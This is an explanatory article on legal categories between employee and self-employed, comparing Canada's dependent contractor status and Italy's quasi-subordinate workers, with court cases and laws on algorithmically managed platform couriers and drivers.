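# Employment categories between employee and self-employed, and how well they fit work managed or replaced by AI

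## Employees, the self-employed and the categories between them

An intermediate employment category is a legal status between employee and self-employed. People who hold it sell their services on their own account, but the law gives them some of an employee's rights because most of them depend on one client for their living. *The Subjects of Labor Law* (Davidov, Freedland and Kountouris, 2015), which compares several legal systems, shows that Canada, Germany, Italy and Sweden have had such a status for decades. The United Kingdom and Spain followed later, and legislators elsewhere have since written versions for people who find work through apps such as Uber.

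### What depends on the sorting

Employment law in most countries sorts people who work for pay into two groups. An employee works under someone else's direction and has the full set of employment rights. A self-employed person, called an independent contractor in North America, sells services on their own account and has few or none of those rights.

The OECD study *Labour market regulation 4.0* describes employment status as a gateway to rights and protections. Employees can generally count on the minimum wage (where there is one), limits on working hours, overtime pay, paid holidays, protection against unfair dismissal, and insurance against sickness, accidents and unemployment. The self-employed usually cannot. Employees may also bargain collectively over pay, whereas competition law usually bars the self-employed from doing so, because businesses that agree on a price are fixing it.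 The rationale for these differences is that the self-employed run a business and accept its risks in return for its profits.

Employees also cost more than self-employed people. Employers pay social contributions, which finance pensions and benefits, while clients who hire a self-employed person often pay none. In the Netherlands, where the self-employed also received generous tax deductions, the OECD estimated that an employee on the average wage cost around 30% more in total than a self-employed person.

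That gap tempts firms into misclassification, which means treating a person as self-employed when they meet the legal test for a better protected status. Some firms do it by mistake, and some workers go along with it because they pay less tax. The worker loses rights, competitors who follow the rules face higher costs, and the state loses money. The US Government Accountability Office put the tax lost through misclassification at $44.3 billion for the tax years 2008 to 2010.

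Some legal scholars want to abolish the line between employees and the self-employed and protect everyone who works. Davidov (2017), in *The Status of Uber Drivers*, objects that this would weaken the protection. Society can expect much more from a large firm with permanent staff than from a household that calls in a plumber twice a year, so a single set of rights for both would have to be light enough for the household. If he is right, the law needs a line somewhere, and the remaining questions are where to draw it and whether one is enough.

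### Subordination and economic dependence

Statutes seldom define "employee" usefully, so courts have developed tests that weigh many factors together. Canadian courts sometimes use four factors (control, ownership of tools, chance of profit and risk of loss), while American courts use 13 or even 20. In 2006 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, recommended 14 indicators. One of these indicators is personal service, which means the worker must do the work themselves and not send someone else. In most countries the wording of the contract carries little weight, because the stronger party nearly always drafts it.

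Davidov and colleagues found that the long lists reduce to much the same two questions everywhere. The first is whether the person is subordinate, meaning that they work under another's instructions, organisation and discipline. The second is whether the person is economically dependent, meaning that they rely on one client for most of their income, even if that client gives no instructions. Most courts put more weight on subordination.

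An office clerk is easy to classify. The clerk is plainly subordinate, because he or she arrives at nine, does the tasks a manager sets and risks a warning for coming late. The clerk is also economically dependent, because the whole salary comes from one employer.

A plumber with forty customers is just as easy to classify. Customers point out the leaking tap but have no say in how the plumber mends it. If they all bring in about the same, losing one costs the plumber 2.5% of the year's income. The plumber is neither subordinate to the customers nor economically dependent on any one of them, so there is little reason to make forty households share the plumber's holiday pay.

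Suppose a driver owns a van and delivers parcels for a single firm. The driver chooses the route, pays for fuel and repairs, and may send a cousin as a substitute. On the test of subordination, this looks like a small business. But suppose the firm pays the driver €4,000 a month and the van costs €1,500 to run, leaving €2,500. If the firm cuts its rate per parcel by a tenth, the driver receives €3,600 and has €2,100 left, a fall of 16%. If the firm ends the contract, the driver loses the income but still has to repay the van loan. The driver is at least as dependent as the clerk, without being clearly subordinate.

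This is a real group. Many Canadian truck drivers own their vehicle and have a single client, and Davidov and colleagues note that they fall outside the ordinary definition of an employee while sharing many of an employee's vulnerabilities. An intermediate category is meant for them. Davidov's own proposal has two parts. Courts should ask for less proof of subordination as dependence grows, and where there is dependence with no subordination at all, an intermediate category should still bring rights such as the minimum wage and collective bargaining, since those answer a problem of income and have little to do with who gives the orders. (He would not count a rich spouse or an unrelated second job against the worker. What matters is whether the person can spread the risk within the same line of work.)

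Self-employed people fairly often meet one of the two conditions without the other, according to *Extent of dependent self-employment in the European Union* (Horodnic, Williams and Horodnic, 2023), which used data on the 160,245 self-employed respondents to the EU's 2021 labour force survey. Of all the self-employed, 13.9% had only one client or earned at least 75% of their income from a main one, and 19% did not decide their own working hours. Among those without staff, only 3.2% met both conditions. So most people who depend on one client set their own hours, and most of those whose hours someone else sets do not depend on one client. Working hours are a weak measure of subordination, though, because a music teacher whose pupils can only come after school might well answer that the clients decide the hours.

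The case against an intermediate category is that firms will use it for people who would otherwise be employees, as well as for workers such as van drivers. Luxembourg's government told the European Commission in 2007 that the supposed middle group was artificial, and that the real problem was employees whom firms had misclassified as self-employed. *A Critical Examination of a Third Employment Category for On-Demand Work* (Cherry and Aloisi, 2018) looks at five countries that had tried such a category. It finds that firms in Italy cut costs by moving employees into a new status with fewer rights, and it favors making employee status the default for most people who work through apps. The OECD does not go quite so far, but it warns that a category with vague boundaries encourages firms to downgrade employees.

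Davidov and colleagues accept part of this. In their view, an intermediate category should never be used to fix misclassification, only to protect people who would not be employees even if everyone were honest. That seems right as a design principle. Whether it holds when firms want to save money depends on how much cheaper the new status is than employment, and how easily a firm can move a clerk into it.

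### Management by software

Platform work is paid work assigned through an app or website that connects customers with workers. It has brought the van driver's problem before courts around the world and made it harder to resolve, because the firm now directs the work through software. Using software to assign, price, monitor or rate work, or to discipline workers, is called algorithmic management.

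Consider a driver who logs in to a ride-hailing app at noon:

- The app offers a trip, which the driver can accept or decline.
- The company's software has already set the fare and the driver's share of it.
- During the trip the phone reports the car's position, so the company has a record of the route and the time.
- Afterwards the passenger rates the driver, and the rating can affect which trips come next.
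- If the ratings sink, or the driver cancels too often, or the software flags possible fraud, the company may suspend the account, and the income stops.

Nobody has given the driver an order. The driver could have stayed at home, declined the trip or logged off at one o'clock, and a court looking for a supervisor will not find one. But a driver who knows that cancellations and low ratings lead to fewer trips will cancel less and be friendlier to passengers. Through these consequences, the company gets much of what it would have got from a supervisor.

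Like drivers, many people who do professional work remotely through online platforms are monitored as they work. In a survey of these workers by two EU agencies, summarised in WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026), three-quarters reported constant time tracking, two-thirds said the platform monitored their communications, and half worked under screen surveillance.

*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) draws on interviews in India with 16 people who drive, deliver or do home services through apps, and 21 others who know the sector. The workers described the app as their manager, but believed that a human team behind it controlled the rules. They complained of penalties for things like traffic, and of chat support that could not deal with a serious grievance. The sample is small, but the workers' belief points to something the legal test can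 miss. People in the company choose what the software rewards and punishes, so the app's rules are still instructions from those people.

Davidov examines Uber's position in the United States and Britain around 2017 and concludes that its drivers should be employees, with no need for an intermediate category. He grants that drivers had real freedom over when and how much to work, and that this counts against subordination. Californian courts had treated Uber's power to drop a driver at any time as a leading sign of control, but he gives this little weight because any business can drop a supplier. In his view, subordination arose because Uber used ratings and data from the app to check that drivers kept to its rules. Uber also set the price alone, which left drivers almost no way to earn more except by working longer.

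Someone who thinks control over one's own time matters most can accept all of those facts and reach the opposite conclusion. Davidov attributes that view to two American scholars, Means and Seiner, and rejects it. The two sides disagree about how much weight each factor should get, which is one reason courts have ruled differently on near-identical apps. The OECD gives another reason. Research finds lasting differences between judges in the same court system, so the outcome depends partly on who hears the case.

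The newest attempt to settle how platform workers are classified is the ILO's Convention No. 193, which its annual conference adopted in June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It binds only the countries that ratify it. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, explains that Article 9 requires governments to ensure workers are classified correctly, based mainly on the facts of their work and pay and taking into account the particular features of platforms. He reads it as allowing the use of software to allocate jobs, set prices, rate people or close accounts to count as evidence of subordination. He assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and employers may well read the article more narrowly.

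Other articles of the convention apply to employees and the self-employed alike. Platforms must tell people before they start about the automated systems that will monitor or evaluate them, and must explain in writing, on request, significant automated decisions that harm their access to work. Although the convention was written to cover everyone on a platform, it guarantees the minimum wage, its most expensive right, only to people in an employment relationship. It asks governments to consider a minimum wage for the rest.

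Algorithmic management directs human workers, whereas an AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps itself, with little human direction. For instance, an agent asked to settle a disputed invoice might read the correspondence, check the accounts, write to the supplier and record the payment.

### Four questions for comparing laws

Countries' statutes differ greatly, but they can be compared by whom the law covers, which rights follow, how many people use the status, and how long the law took to settle.

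Coverage depends on the wording of the test. Many laws set a dependency threshold, the share of income that must come from one client before the intermediate category applies. Portugal's is 50%. Sweden has no threshold and covers people whose position is essentially that of an employee. With a fixed threshold, people know whether they are covered, but a client can easily avoid the rules by keeping someone just below it. A looser standard is harder to avoid but also harder to predict. A firm can also get around a requirement for personal service by writing a right to send a substitute into the contract, even when nobody expects the worker to use it.

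The rights vary even more than the tests. According to the OECD, Portugal's category gave workers access to social insurance, including unemployment and parental benefits, while Sweden's gave them collective bargaining rights and reasonable notice when the contract ended. These rights also determine how much a category costs a firm compared with employment, and so how strong the firm's incentive is to move employees into it.

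The people who could qualify for a status and the people who hold it can be very different groups, and even the first is hard to count. For 2021, Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, classed 9% of the self-employed without staff as economically dependent because they had few clients and little or no say over how they ran their business. The OECD counted people with one dominant client in 2017 and got 16% of the self-employed. The 2021 labour force survey, using its two conditions, gave 3.2%. These figures measure different things, and none follows any country's legal definition.

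The time a law takes can be divided into three intervals, and a country can be quick in one and very slow in another. The first runs from the start of a new practice to the passing of a statute. De Stefano wrote the ILO's first paper on platform work in 2016, and the convention came ten years later. Ratification and national laws are still to follow.

The second interval runs from the statute, or from the practice itself if no statute covers it, to a final ruling that other courts must follow. It may never end, because a case can settle, which pays the people in it but leaves the question open for everyone else. Cherry and Aloisi report that the largest American suit over Uber drivers, which dated from 2013, had been in the process of settling for more than a year when they wrote, and that other platform cases had settled without deciding whether the workers were employees.

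The third interval, between a ruling and a change in the firm's conduct, is the easiest to overlook, because a firm that loses in court may change its contracts or its app and leave the work much as it was. In Israel during the 1990s, the labour courts acted firmly against mass misclassification. They ignored what the contracts said, resolved doubtful cases in the worker's favour and awarded back pay, which worked quite well according to Davidov and colleagues. Employers then quickly turned to other ways of avoiding the cost, and the courts were much slower to respond the second time.

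## Canada: dependent contractors counted as employees

By the mid-1960s many Canadian plumbers, craftsmen and other tradespeople had set up their own businesses, with no staff and often with one larger firm as almost their only customer. In *The Dependent Contractor* (1965), the law professor Harry Arthurs argued that the law treated them unjustly. He saw the same problem among truck drivers who owned their vehicles, taxi drivers, fishermen, farmers, peddlers and people who leased service stations. He called them all dependent contractors, because they were legally contractors but depended on someone else for their living.

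Dependent contractors had no right to negotiate through a union, because collective bargaining law covered only employees. Competition law treated truck owners who agreed on a rate per load as price-fixers. Arthurs thought this also caused trouble in the wider labour market. Dependent contractors competed with unionised employees for the same work, and their attempts to organise without a legal procedure often led to economic pressure and court cases. He recommended extending collective bargaining law to them and exempting them from competition law.

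Labour boards, the tribunals that administer collective bargaining law in Canada, had once been able to deal with such cases themselves. Fudge, Tucker and Vosko (2002), in *The Legal Concept of Employment*, explain that the federal wartime regulations of 1944 protected employees without defining the word, and some early boards looked mainly at economic dependence. The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal then overruled one board, holding that "employee" had its ordinary legal meaning and that fishers who owned their own boats were partners in a business. After that, boards generally applied the courts' narrower tests.

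A federal task force appointed in 1966 took up Arthurs's idea, and between 1972 and 1977 British Columbia, Saskatchewan, Manitoba, Ontario, Nova Scotia, Newfoundland and the federal government changed their laws. In 1974 British Columbia's labour board called his article the "one law review article which has had an impact on the real world".

British Columbia and Ontario defined dependent contractors broadly in their new laws, while the federal law covered only truck owners and certain fishers. Manitoba and Saskatchewan let their boards decide whether collective bargaining suited a group of workers, without first settling whether they were employees. Parliament never enacted the exemption from competition law that Arthurs wanted, but by 2002 nobody had brought a competition case against dependent contractors for bargaining.

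### The definition and how boards apply it

Ontario's definition of a dependent contractor dates from 1975. It covers a person who works for someone else for pay, with or without a contract of employment, and whether or not they own their tools or vehicle. The person must be in "a position of economic dependence" on the other party and have a duty to work for it, in a relationship "more closely resembling the relationship of an employee than that of an independent contractor". A separate line defines "employee" to include a dependent contractor.

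Suppose a haulage firm that employs fifty drivers wants to avoid a union, so it sells them their trucks and signs them up as fifty small businesses. If they still drive for the firm on its terms, the board can find that they are dependent contractors, and they keep the right to unionise. The legislature created no separate category with cheaper bargaining rights for the firm to move them into, which was Italy's mistake. Cherry and Aloisi conclude that in Canada the category widened the definition of employee.

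Ontario still treats dependent contractors differently in one way, giving them their own bargaining unit unless most of them vote to join the other employees. British Columbia puts both groups in the same unit. Fudge, Tucker and Vosko report that some labour lawyers think separate units may help firms keep using dependent contractors, because a shared unit could remove the savings from doing so.

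In *Canadian Union of Postal Workers v Foodora Inc* (2020), a decision about food couriers, the Ontario Labour Relations Board applied the definition of a dependent contractor using eleven factors from a 1981 case about burlesque entertainers, none of which is decisive alone. The board considers whether workers can send a substitute, who owns the tools, whether business skill can raise workers' profit, whether they sell to many customers, whether they can refuse work, and whether they can vary their fees. It also considers how closely the work is integrated into the company's business, how specialised it is, who controls how it is done, how the company pays, and whether conditions resemble those of ordinary employees.

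Ontario's courts, which decide whether a contractor deserves notice when the work ends, consider the share of income that comes from one client. In 2019 the Court of Appeal held that a lawyer who got 39.9% of her earnings from one client was not dependent on it. The province's labour board gives that share less weight. It refuses to set a percentage and asks whether the terms of the work make people dependent. In 1985 it found that a driver for an Ottawa newspaper did not have the kind of dependence the law required, even though his whole income came from the company, because nothing stopped him from working for others. In 2001 it held that carriers for the *Toronto Star* could be dependent contractors even if they had second or third jobs.

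That second ruling corrected a bias toward people who worked nearly full-time for one company. Walchuk (2025), in *Dependent Contractors and the Ontario Labour Relations Board*, traces the board's cases since the 1970s and finds that it protected these workers most readily. The board's 1985 newspaper ruling had shut out casual and part-time workers, who arguably needed a union at least as much.

### Was the category necessary?

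Michael Bendel, writing in the *University of Toronto Law Journal* in 1982, called the category unnecessary and flawed. He thought labour boards could already protect nearly all dependent contractors by asking whether their work was an integral part of the company's business, so the new provisions had changed coverage little, if at all. He also thought a special definition for some near-employees might lead boards to read the law narrowly for others, and that boards now had to draw a second vague line, between dependent and independent contractors. He wanted to repeal the provisions and define an employee as anyone whose contract was suitable for collective bargaining.

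Some later evidence supports him. Quebec never adopted the category, but its labour tribunal has read "employee" broadly enough to include people who would be dependent contractors elsewhere. The federal board did the same for contractors outside trucking and fishing, the only industries in its statutory definition. But the federal example also counts against his fear of narrow reading, since the board went beyond a narrow definition.

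The Nova Scotia fishers' case is still a reason to want a statute, because the board there stretched the word "employee" on its own authority and lost in court. Walchuk adds that Bendel himself admitted boards had not always explained how they reached their results, and that in 1978 Ontario's board found the new definition less confusing than its earlier tests. Bendel may have been right that a generous board could manage without the category, but workers would then have had to rely on the courts not to overturn that board's decisions.

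### The Foodora decision

In August 2019, couriers for the food delivery company Foodora in Toronto and Mississauga voted on whether the Canadian Union of Postal Workers should represent them. Foodora argued that they were independent contractors with no right to unionize, and the board sealed the ballot box until it ruled on their status.

The couriers' contracts called them independent contractors, and they could not negotiate the terms. They supplied their own phone, delivery bag, and bicycle or car. Foodora typically paid C$4.50 per order plus C$1 per kilometre.

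Foodora's algorithm drew up each week's shifts from expected demand. On Wednesdays at 10:00 the top-ranked 30% of couriers chose their shifts, and the rest waited until 11:00. During a shift the app offered orders to nearby couriers and worked out the best route. Couriers who wanted a break or an early finish had to ask a dispatcher, who nearly always agreed. Dispatchers also recorded "strikes" at three levels, from low (such as tapping the wrong button and not reporting it at once) to high (such as faking a GPS location to avoid orders). Couriers with strikes risked losing early access to shifts, and Foodora ended some couriers' contracts for delays, late logins or sharing an account.

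Foodora stressed that dispatchers seldom contacted couriers. The board agreed but took this as a sign of the company's control, because dispatchers had little to do when the app monitored deliveries so well. The company's right and ability to control the work mattered, however rarely a person stepped in. This approach deals with the lack of a human supervisor more directly than most tests of subordination do.

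On tools, the board compared the courier's bicycle to a labourer's shovel on a building site, and the app to the contractor's backhoe. On profit, it found that couriers could earn more only by working harder or faster. They could not advertise, offer discounts, build up regular customers or send a substitute.

The hardest point for the union was economic dependence, because all four couriers it called as witnesses also worked elsewhere. One earned about C$5,100 from Foodora between January and early August 2019 and about C$4,400 from Uber Eats in roughly the same months. He also made about C$10,000 a year as a musician. If the music income came in evenly, Foodora provided about a third of his earnings, so a dependency threshold of 50% would have excluded him. The board treated him like anyone with several part-time jobs, who is still an employee at each one.

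Foodora also objected that the four couriers were unusually active, averaging C$439 a week against C$245 for all couriers who worked in that period. The board agreed but gave the figures little weight. This makes sense if dependence is judged by the terms of the work rather than by earnings. But someone who takes an occasional shift then has the same status as someone who relies on the job for a living, and a critic could fairly say that "economic dependence" has become mostly a matter of control.

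In February 2020, about six months after the vote, the board ruled that the couriers were dependent contractors. This was its first case about app-based work, but it saw little new in the facts and relied on its older cases about truck drivers, taxi drivers and newspaper carriers. Foodora then closed its Canadian business before the couriers had a collective agreement, which left them with no company to bargain with.

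A second Ontario case, over Uber drivers, ended without a ruling when Uber and the United Food and Commercial Workers union made a voluntary deal. Under the deal, the union helps drivers who have lost access to their accounts. After four years, 5,128 workers had used this help and 1,159 had regained access to the app, according to Uber figures reported by rabble.ca.

### Pay floors for app-based work

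In labour board cases, dependent contractors' rights are limited to bargaining. Minimum wages, overtime and paid holidays come from a separate employment standards law, which the legislatures did not extend to dependent contractors. British Columbia's government ignored a 1994 recommendation to extend it. Ontario's government declined a similar recommendation, according to Doorey's *"Autonomous Worker" Regulation* (2020), although Doorey thinks the law may already cover many app workers because the board interprets it generously. In a later federal report, Arthurs himself proposed a new "autonomous worker" category with only some employment standards, partly because many contractors valued their tax deductions and the freedom to serve several customers.

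British Columbia has since declared platform workers employees for the purposes of its employment standards law, the same approach as in the 1970s, but this time with a special set of rules. Doorey (2026), in *Here's What's In the First UBER Collective Agreement in North America*, calls these standards watered down and says Uber lobbied heavily over them. Since June 2026 ride-hailing and delivery workers must receive at least C$21.90 an hour, which is 120% of the general minimum wage of C$18.25. They also get a vehicle allowance (45 cents a kilometre for Uber drivers) and keep all their tips, and the company must give notice and a reason when it closes a worker's account.

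The floor applies only to "engaged time", from accepting a job until it ends. A driver who is logged in for ten hours and engaged for six of them is guaranteed C$131.40, or C$13.14 for each hour logged in. The extra 20% makes up for waiting only when the driver is engaged for at least five-sixths of the time logged in.

Ontario's Digital Platform Workers' Rights Act, in force since July 2025, applies to people who drive or deliver through apps, whether or not they are employees. It entitles them to at least the general minimum wage, but only for time on an assignment. Companies must explain in writing why they have removed a worker's access to the app, and must usually give two weeks' notice if the removal lasts 24 hours or more.

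In British Columbia, the dependent contractor category and the new legal minimums now apply to the same drivers. The union won the right to represent Uber drivers in Greater Victoria in July 2025, and Uber did not dispute that they were dependent contractors. *Victoria Uber Drivers Get Wage Bonuses, Wellness Fund* (Phan Nay, 2026) reports that 99% of voting drivers approved a four-year agreement in April 2026. Its basic pay matches the legal minimum. One driver told Phan Nay that many colleagues had made about C$30 an hour until the new rules came in and their pay fell to the minimum. This single account cannot show that the rules caused the fall. The province is reviewing the rules.

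The agreement adds quarterly bonuses of C$75 to C$600. It also lets drivers challenge low ratings and account closures before an independent arbitrator, which Doorey considers more important. He expects arbitrators to apply their usual test of reasonableness if Uber introduces new forms of surveillance or AI. In September 2026 the agreement was due to cover about 1,000 more drivers (Phan Nay 2026, *Uber Union Expands to Kamloops and Kelowna*).

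The number of dependent contractors in Canada is hard to know because nobody registers as one, and the question of who qualifies usually comes up only when workers organise. The groups that have won agreements are small. They include about 2,000 Uber drivers in British Columbia and, before them, 2,000 *Toronto Star* carriers, who got a first contract after a three-week strike, according to HR Reporter. By comparison, Statistics Canada counted 927,000 people who had done some platform work in the year to December 2023.

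## Italy: quasi-subordinate workers and the cost of a cheaper category

Italy's intermediate category began as a by-product of a law about court procedure. Law 533/1973 gave employees a faster route through the courts and extended it to commercial agents and other self-employed people whose work for a client was continuous, coordinated with the client's business and done mainly by themselves, even without subordination. Lawyers came to call these self-employed workers *lavoratori parasubordinati*, or quasi-subordinate workers. Their contracts became known as co.co.co., short for coordinated and continuous collaboration, and the workers as collaborators.

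The law did not require economic dependence, so a bookkeeper with five regular clients could qualify as easily as one with a single client. Cherry and Aloisi explain that collaborators could use the labour courts but were not covered by the rest of employment law. A collaborator who lost a contract for no good reason could get a quick hearing before a specialist judge, but had no protection under dismissal law.

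Italian courts read subordination narrowly, which left plenty of room for the new status. Perulli (2020), in *The legal and jurisprudential evolution of the notion of employee*, contrasts them with courts in Germany and France, which gradually widened the notion of an employee. Italy's Civil Code of 1942 defines an employee as someone who works under the employer's direction, and judges came to look for specific orders about how to do the work. General instructions were not enough, since a self-employed collaborator might get those too. The courts relaxed the test for journalists, doctors and managers, whose employers rarely give detailed orders.

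Suppose a woman writes product descriptions for a furniture shop. If the manager tells her each morning which sofa to describe and how, she is an employee. If the manager agrees a list with her once a month and asks her to come in on Tuesdays, a court could well call that coordination. She would have to sue before a judge who suspected the label was false could disregard it. The judge would consider whether she had fixed hours, a regular salary and no business risk.

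### What a firm saved

At first neither collaborators nor their clients paid pension contributions on these contracts. Law 335/1995 introduced a contribution of 10% of the fee from 1996, with the client paying two-thirds. The rate for employees was about 32%.

That difference made arbitrage, or choosing a job's legal category by its price, worthwhile. For example, a firm in 2003 might have €20,000 a year to pay whoever does a job in its accounts office. By then the collaborators' rate had risen to 14%. In the calculation below, the employee gets the legal minimum of four weeks' paid holiday and the collaborator works all year. The calculation leaves out smaller items, such as the employer's contribution to unemployment insurance, which would widen the gap.

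| | Employee | Collaborator |
|---|---|---|
| Annual pay or fee | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Firm's pension contribution | €4,762 (23.81%) | €1,867 (two-thirds of 14%) |
| Severance pay the firm sets aside | €1,400 (about 7%) | none |
| Total cost | €26,162 | €21,867 |
| Weeks worked | 48 | 52 |
| Cost per week worked | €545 | €421 |

By relabelling the job, the firm saves €4,295 (16%) a year and gets four more weeks of work, so the collaborator costs 23% less per week worked. The firm can also let the contract expire without giving a reason, a benefit the table does not include.

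The worker may not object at first. An employee's own pension contribution was 8.89% of salary, or €1,778 in this case, while the collaborator's was €933. The collaborator therefore had more left before tax, but lost out later because the pension system received €2,800 for the year instead of €6,540 and the firm owed the collaborator nothing during an illness.

Cherry and Aloisi found that firms increasingly relabelled employees' jobs as quasi-subordinate work. One remedy was to raise the contribution rate for these workers, which Parliament did in steps until it reached 33% in 2018, the same pension rate as for employees. The client's two-thirds share on a €20,000 fee was then €4,400, only €362 less than an employer would pay. Equalising the pension rate took 22 years, and firms could still save on holidays, severance pay and dismissals.

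### The reforms of 2003, 2012 and 2015

Governments also tried to restrict when firms could use the contracts. Legislative Decree 276/2003 required most private clients to name a specific project, programme of work or phase of a programme, which the collaborator would carry out independently. Without a project, the contract counted as permanent employment from its first day. But almost any office job could pass for a "programme of work", so a firm could describe six months of answering customer enquiries as a programme and write a new one when it ended.

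Law 92/2012 tightened the definition of a project. A contract could no longer be based on a programme or phase of work, and the project had to have a final result. It could not consist of routine or repetitive tasks, or merely restate the firm's line of business. Pay had to be at least the minimum for comparable employees in the sector's collective agreement.

The 2012 law also tried to block an obvious way round these rules, which was to have the same person register for VAT and send invoices as an ordinary freelancer. The law presumed that such a freelancer was really a collaborator if two of three conditions held:

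- The work for one client lasted more than eight months a year for two years running.
- That client provided more than 80% of the person's income from self-employment over two years.
- The person had a fixed workstation at the client's premises.

Any two of these conditions included at least one that took two calendar years to establish, so the presumption could hardly have any effect before 2015, when the government repealed it.

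Legislative Decree 81/2015 abolished project contracts but kept the older co.co.co. From January 2016, Article 2 of the decree applied employment rules to any collaboration that was personal, continuous and organised by the client. The woman at the furniture shop would no longer have to prove that the manager gave her precise orders. If the shop fixed her days, her desk and the sequence of her work, she would have an employee's rights whatever her contract said.

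Article 2 addresses the cause of arbitrage, because relabelling a job saves an employer little if the employment rules still apply. The decree came 42 years after the 1973 law and still left gaps. It exempted members of the regulated professions and company directors, and it let the main unions and employers' associations agree on different terms for particular sectors, as they did for call centres.

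### How many people were collaborators

The number of collaborators depends heavily on who is counted. Roughly 1.5 million paid into the special pension fund in the mid-2000s, when the status was near its peak, but the fund also covers company directors and people who collaborate alongside another job. Istat, the national statistics office, counted only about 400,000 collaborators in its labour force survey at the end of 2004.

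The number of project contracts fell after the 2012 reform, and by 2016, the first year Article 2 applied, fewer than a million collaborators were paying into the fund. The reforms probably caused part of this decline, but Italy was also in recession in 2012 and 2013, which cut hiring of every kind. In 2015 the state waived most employer contributions for three years on new permanent hires, and firms that converted collaborators into employees could clear their past liability for misclassifying them.

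It is harder to establish how many collaborators had replaced employees. A pension register records the contract a person has, but not what the firm would have offered if the cheaper contract had not existed. The worked example shows a firm's motive, and Cherry and Aloisi describe the result, but neither gives a percentage.

### Delivery riders and the courts

Food delivery apps arrived in Italy at about the same time as Article 2, and a group of former Foodora riders in Turin brought an early case under it. The riders had been free to decide whether to work a shift, and in 2018 a judge held that this made them self-employed. But once on shift, they had to start from a set zone, switch on the app's location tracking, collect and check the food, and deliver it within 30 minutes or face a €15 penalty.

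The Turin appeal court ruled in 2019 that the riders were not employees but that Article 2 covered them. It saw the article as creating a third category between employment and self-employment. It granted the riders employees' pay but not protection against dismissal.

In ruling 1663/2020, issued in January 2020, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, upheld the outcome but held that Article 2 does not create a third category of worker. It ruled that employment law applies where the client organises the work and that judges may not apply only the parts that seem suitable, although it accepted that some rules might prove incompatible with the work. In *La qualificazione del lavoro su piattaforma*, Leonardi (2026) calls Article 2, read this way, a peculiar rule about which law applies.

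If judges could choose which rights these workers received, firms might again have a cheaper category of worker. The ruling removed that possibility four years after Article 2 took effect. By then Foodora had sold its Italian business to Glovo, a rival delivery company.

According to Perulli, one bill would have called platform workers "operating users", a label that put them on the same footing as customers. Parliament instead passed a law in 2019 that amended Article 2 to mention platforms expressly and added a chapter to the 2015 decree for genuinely self-employed riders.

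Under that chapter, platforms may not pay riders only per delivery unless a collective agreement allows it. Without such an agreement, they must pay an hourly minimum based on agreements in similar sectors, with at least 10% extra for nights, public holidays and bad weather. Riders also get accident insurance and protection against discrimination, and platforms may not cut their work for turning down deliveries.

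In September 2020 the platforms' association used the exception for collective agreements to sign a deal with UGL, one of the smaller union federations. The deal kept riders self-employed and guaranteed them €10 an hour for time spent on deliveries. Waiting time did not count, as under British Columbia's pay floor. The three largest union federations rejected the deal.

A rider could now be an employee under the Civil Code, a collaborator with an employee's rights under Article 2, or a self-employed person with the 2019 minimums. The category depended on fine distinctions about who organised which parts of the work. Leonardi argues that the system needs reordering.

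Two judgments from late 2020 avoided Article 2's difficulties in different ways. In November the Palermo Tribunal ruled that a rider whom Glovo had cut off from its app was an ordinary employee, full-time and permanent. The judge treated the disconnection as a dismissal without written notice, which has no effect in Italian law, so Glovo had to take him back. *Demystifying Flexibility, Exposing the Algorithmic Boss* (2021) describes this as the first Italian decision to class a food delivery rider as an employee. The judge considered the rider's autonomy only notional, because Glovo organised the work and disciplined riders through its booking system. The rider won the pay rates of the service sector's collective agreement and compensation for unpaid time spent waiting for orders.

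In December 2020 the Bologna Tribunal ruled on Deliveroo's booking algorithm without having to decide whether riders were employees. Each Monday riders booked the following week's shifts in three rounds, at 11:00, 15:00 and 17:00, and those with the best scores booked first. Scores depended on how often riders worked at the busiest times and how often they missed booked shifts without cancelling at least 24 hours ahead.

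The system cut riders' access to shifts even when they had been sick or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). A rider who stayed at home with flu or joined a strike could therefore drop to the 17:00 round, when the good shifts had gone.

The judge found that the booking system indirectly discriminated against riders by putting those who took union action at a disadvantage. Deliveroo could argue that it treated everyone alike, since the software took no account of why a rider was absent. But the company did make exceptions for technical faults in the app and for accidents during a delivery, so the judge reasoned that it could tell absences apart and had chosen to ignore strikes. Deliveroo was ordered to pay €50,000 to the unions that had brought the case. It had already stopped using the booking system.

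The Bologna case succeeded because equality law also protects self-employed riders. A single rider would have struggled to bring it, since only someone who knew how Deliveroo calculated the scores could see the harm.

### Prosecutors and the law of 2026

None of these rulings settled riders' status across the country. *Dossier Rider 2025*, by NIdiL CGIL, the union for freelance and temporary workers, still describes riders as self-employed on paper, though the platforms' algorithms organise and direct them. In September 2026 a Turin court ruled that Glovo must pay riders while they wait for orders. The Palermo judge had decided the same point for one rider six years earlier.

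The companies also came under pressure from criminal law. Earlier in 2026 a Milan court placed Glovo's and Deliveroo's Italian companies under judicial supervision over labour exploitation. The offence grew out of campaigns against *caporalato*, the gangmaster system in which middlemen supply cheap farm labour. It covers anyone who takes advantage of workers' need by paying them far too little, whatever their contract says, so prosecutors don't have to prove a rider is an employee. Deliveroo's Italian company has since agreed to raise riders' pay by 40%. According to Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all'algoritmo* (2026), Milan's prosecutors said Glovo's pay increases existed only on paper and the company should hire its riders.

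Decree-Law 62/2026, issued on 30 April, included measures against "digital gangmastering", a term the government borrowed from the prosecutors. Barbieri (2026), in *Memoria Camera dei Deputati*, treated these measures as the government's way of implementing the EU's Platform Work Directive. The union federation CGIL (2026) told parliament that the decree was partial and full of gaps, particularly on the presumption of employment and the burden of proof. Parliament converted the decree into law in June. Its Article 12 contains a presumption of employment for the delivery riders whom the 2019 chapter had covered as self-employed.

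Legislative Decree 208/2026 extended the presumption to other platform work and took effect on 2 December 2026. NT+ Lavoro's *Piattaforme, subordinazione fino a prova contraria* (2026) explains that it applies when the facts point to direction and control, including control through automated systems, and that the platform must then prove otherwise. For contracts that began before 2 December 2026, the new presumption covers only the period from that date.

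Giampiero Falasca, in NT+ Lavoro's *Piattaforme digitali, presunzione relativa di lavoro subordinato* (2026), doubts that this changes the test, since courts could already consider algorithmic control under the Civil Code and Article 2. He expects the change to matter mainly for proof and for inspectors' work. That may still be a large change for riders, because the company holds most of the evidence about how its software works.

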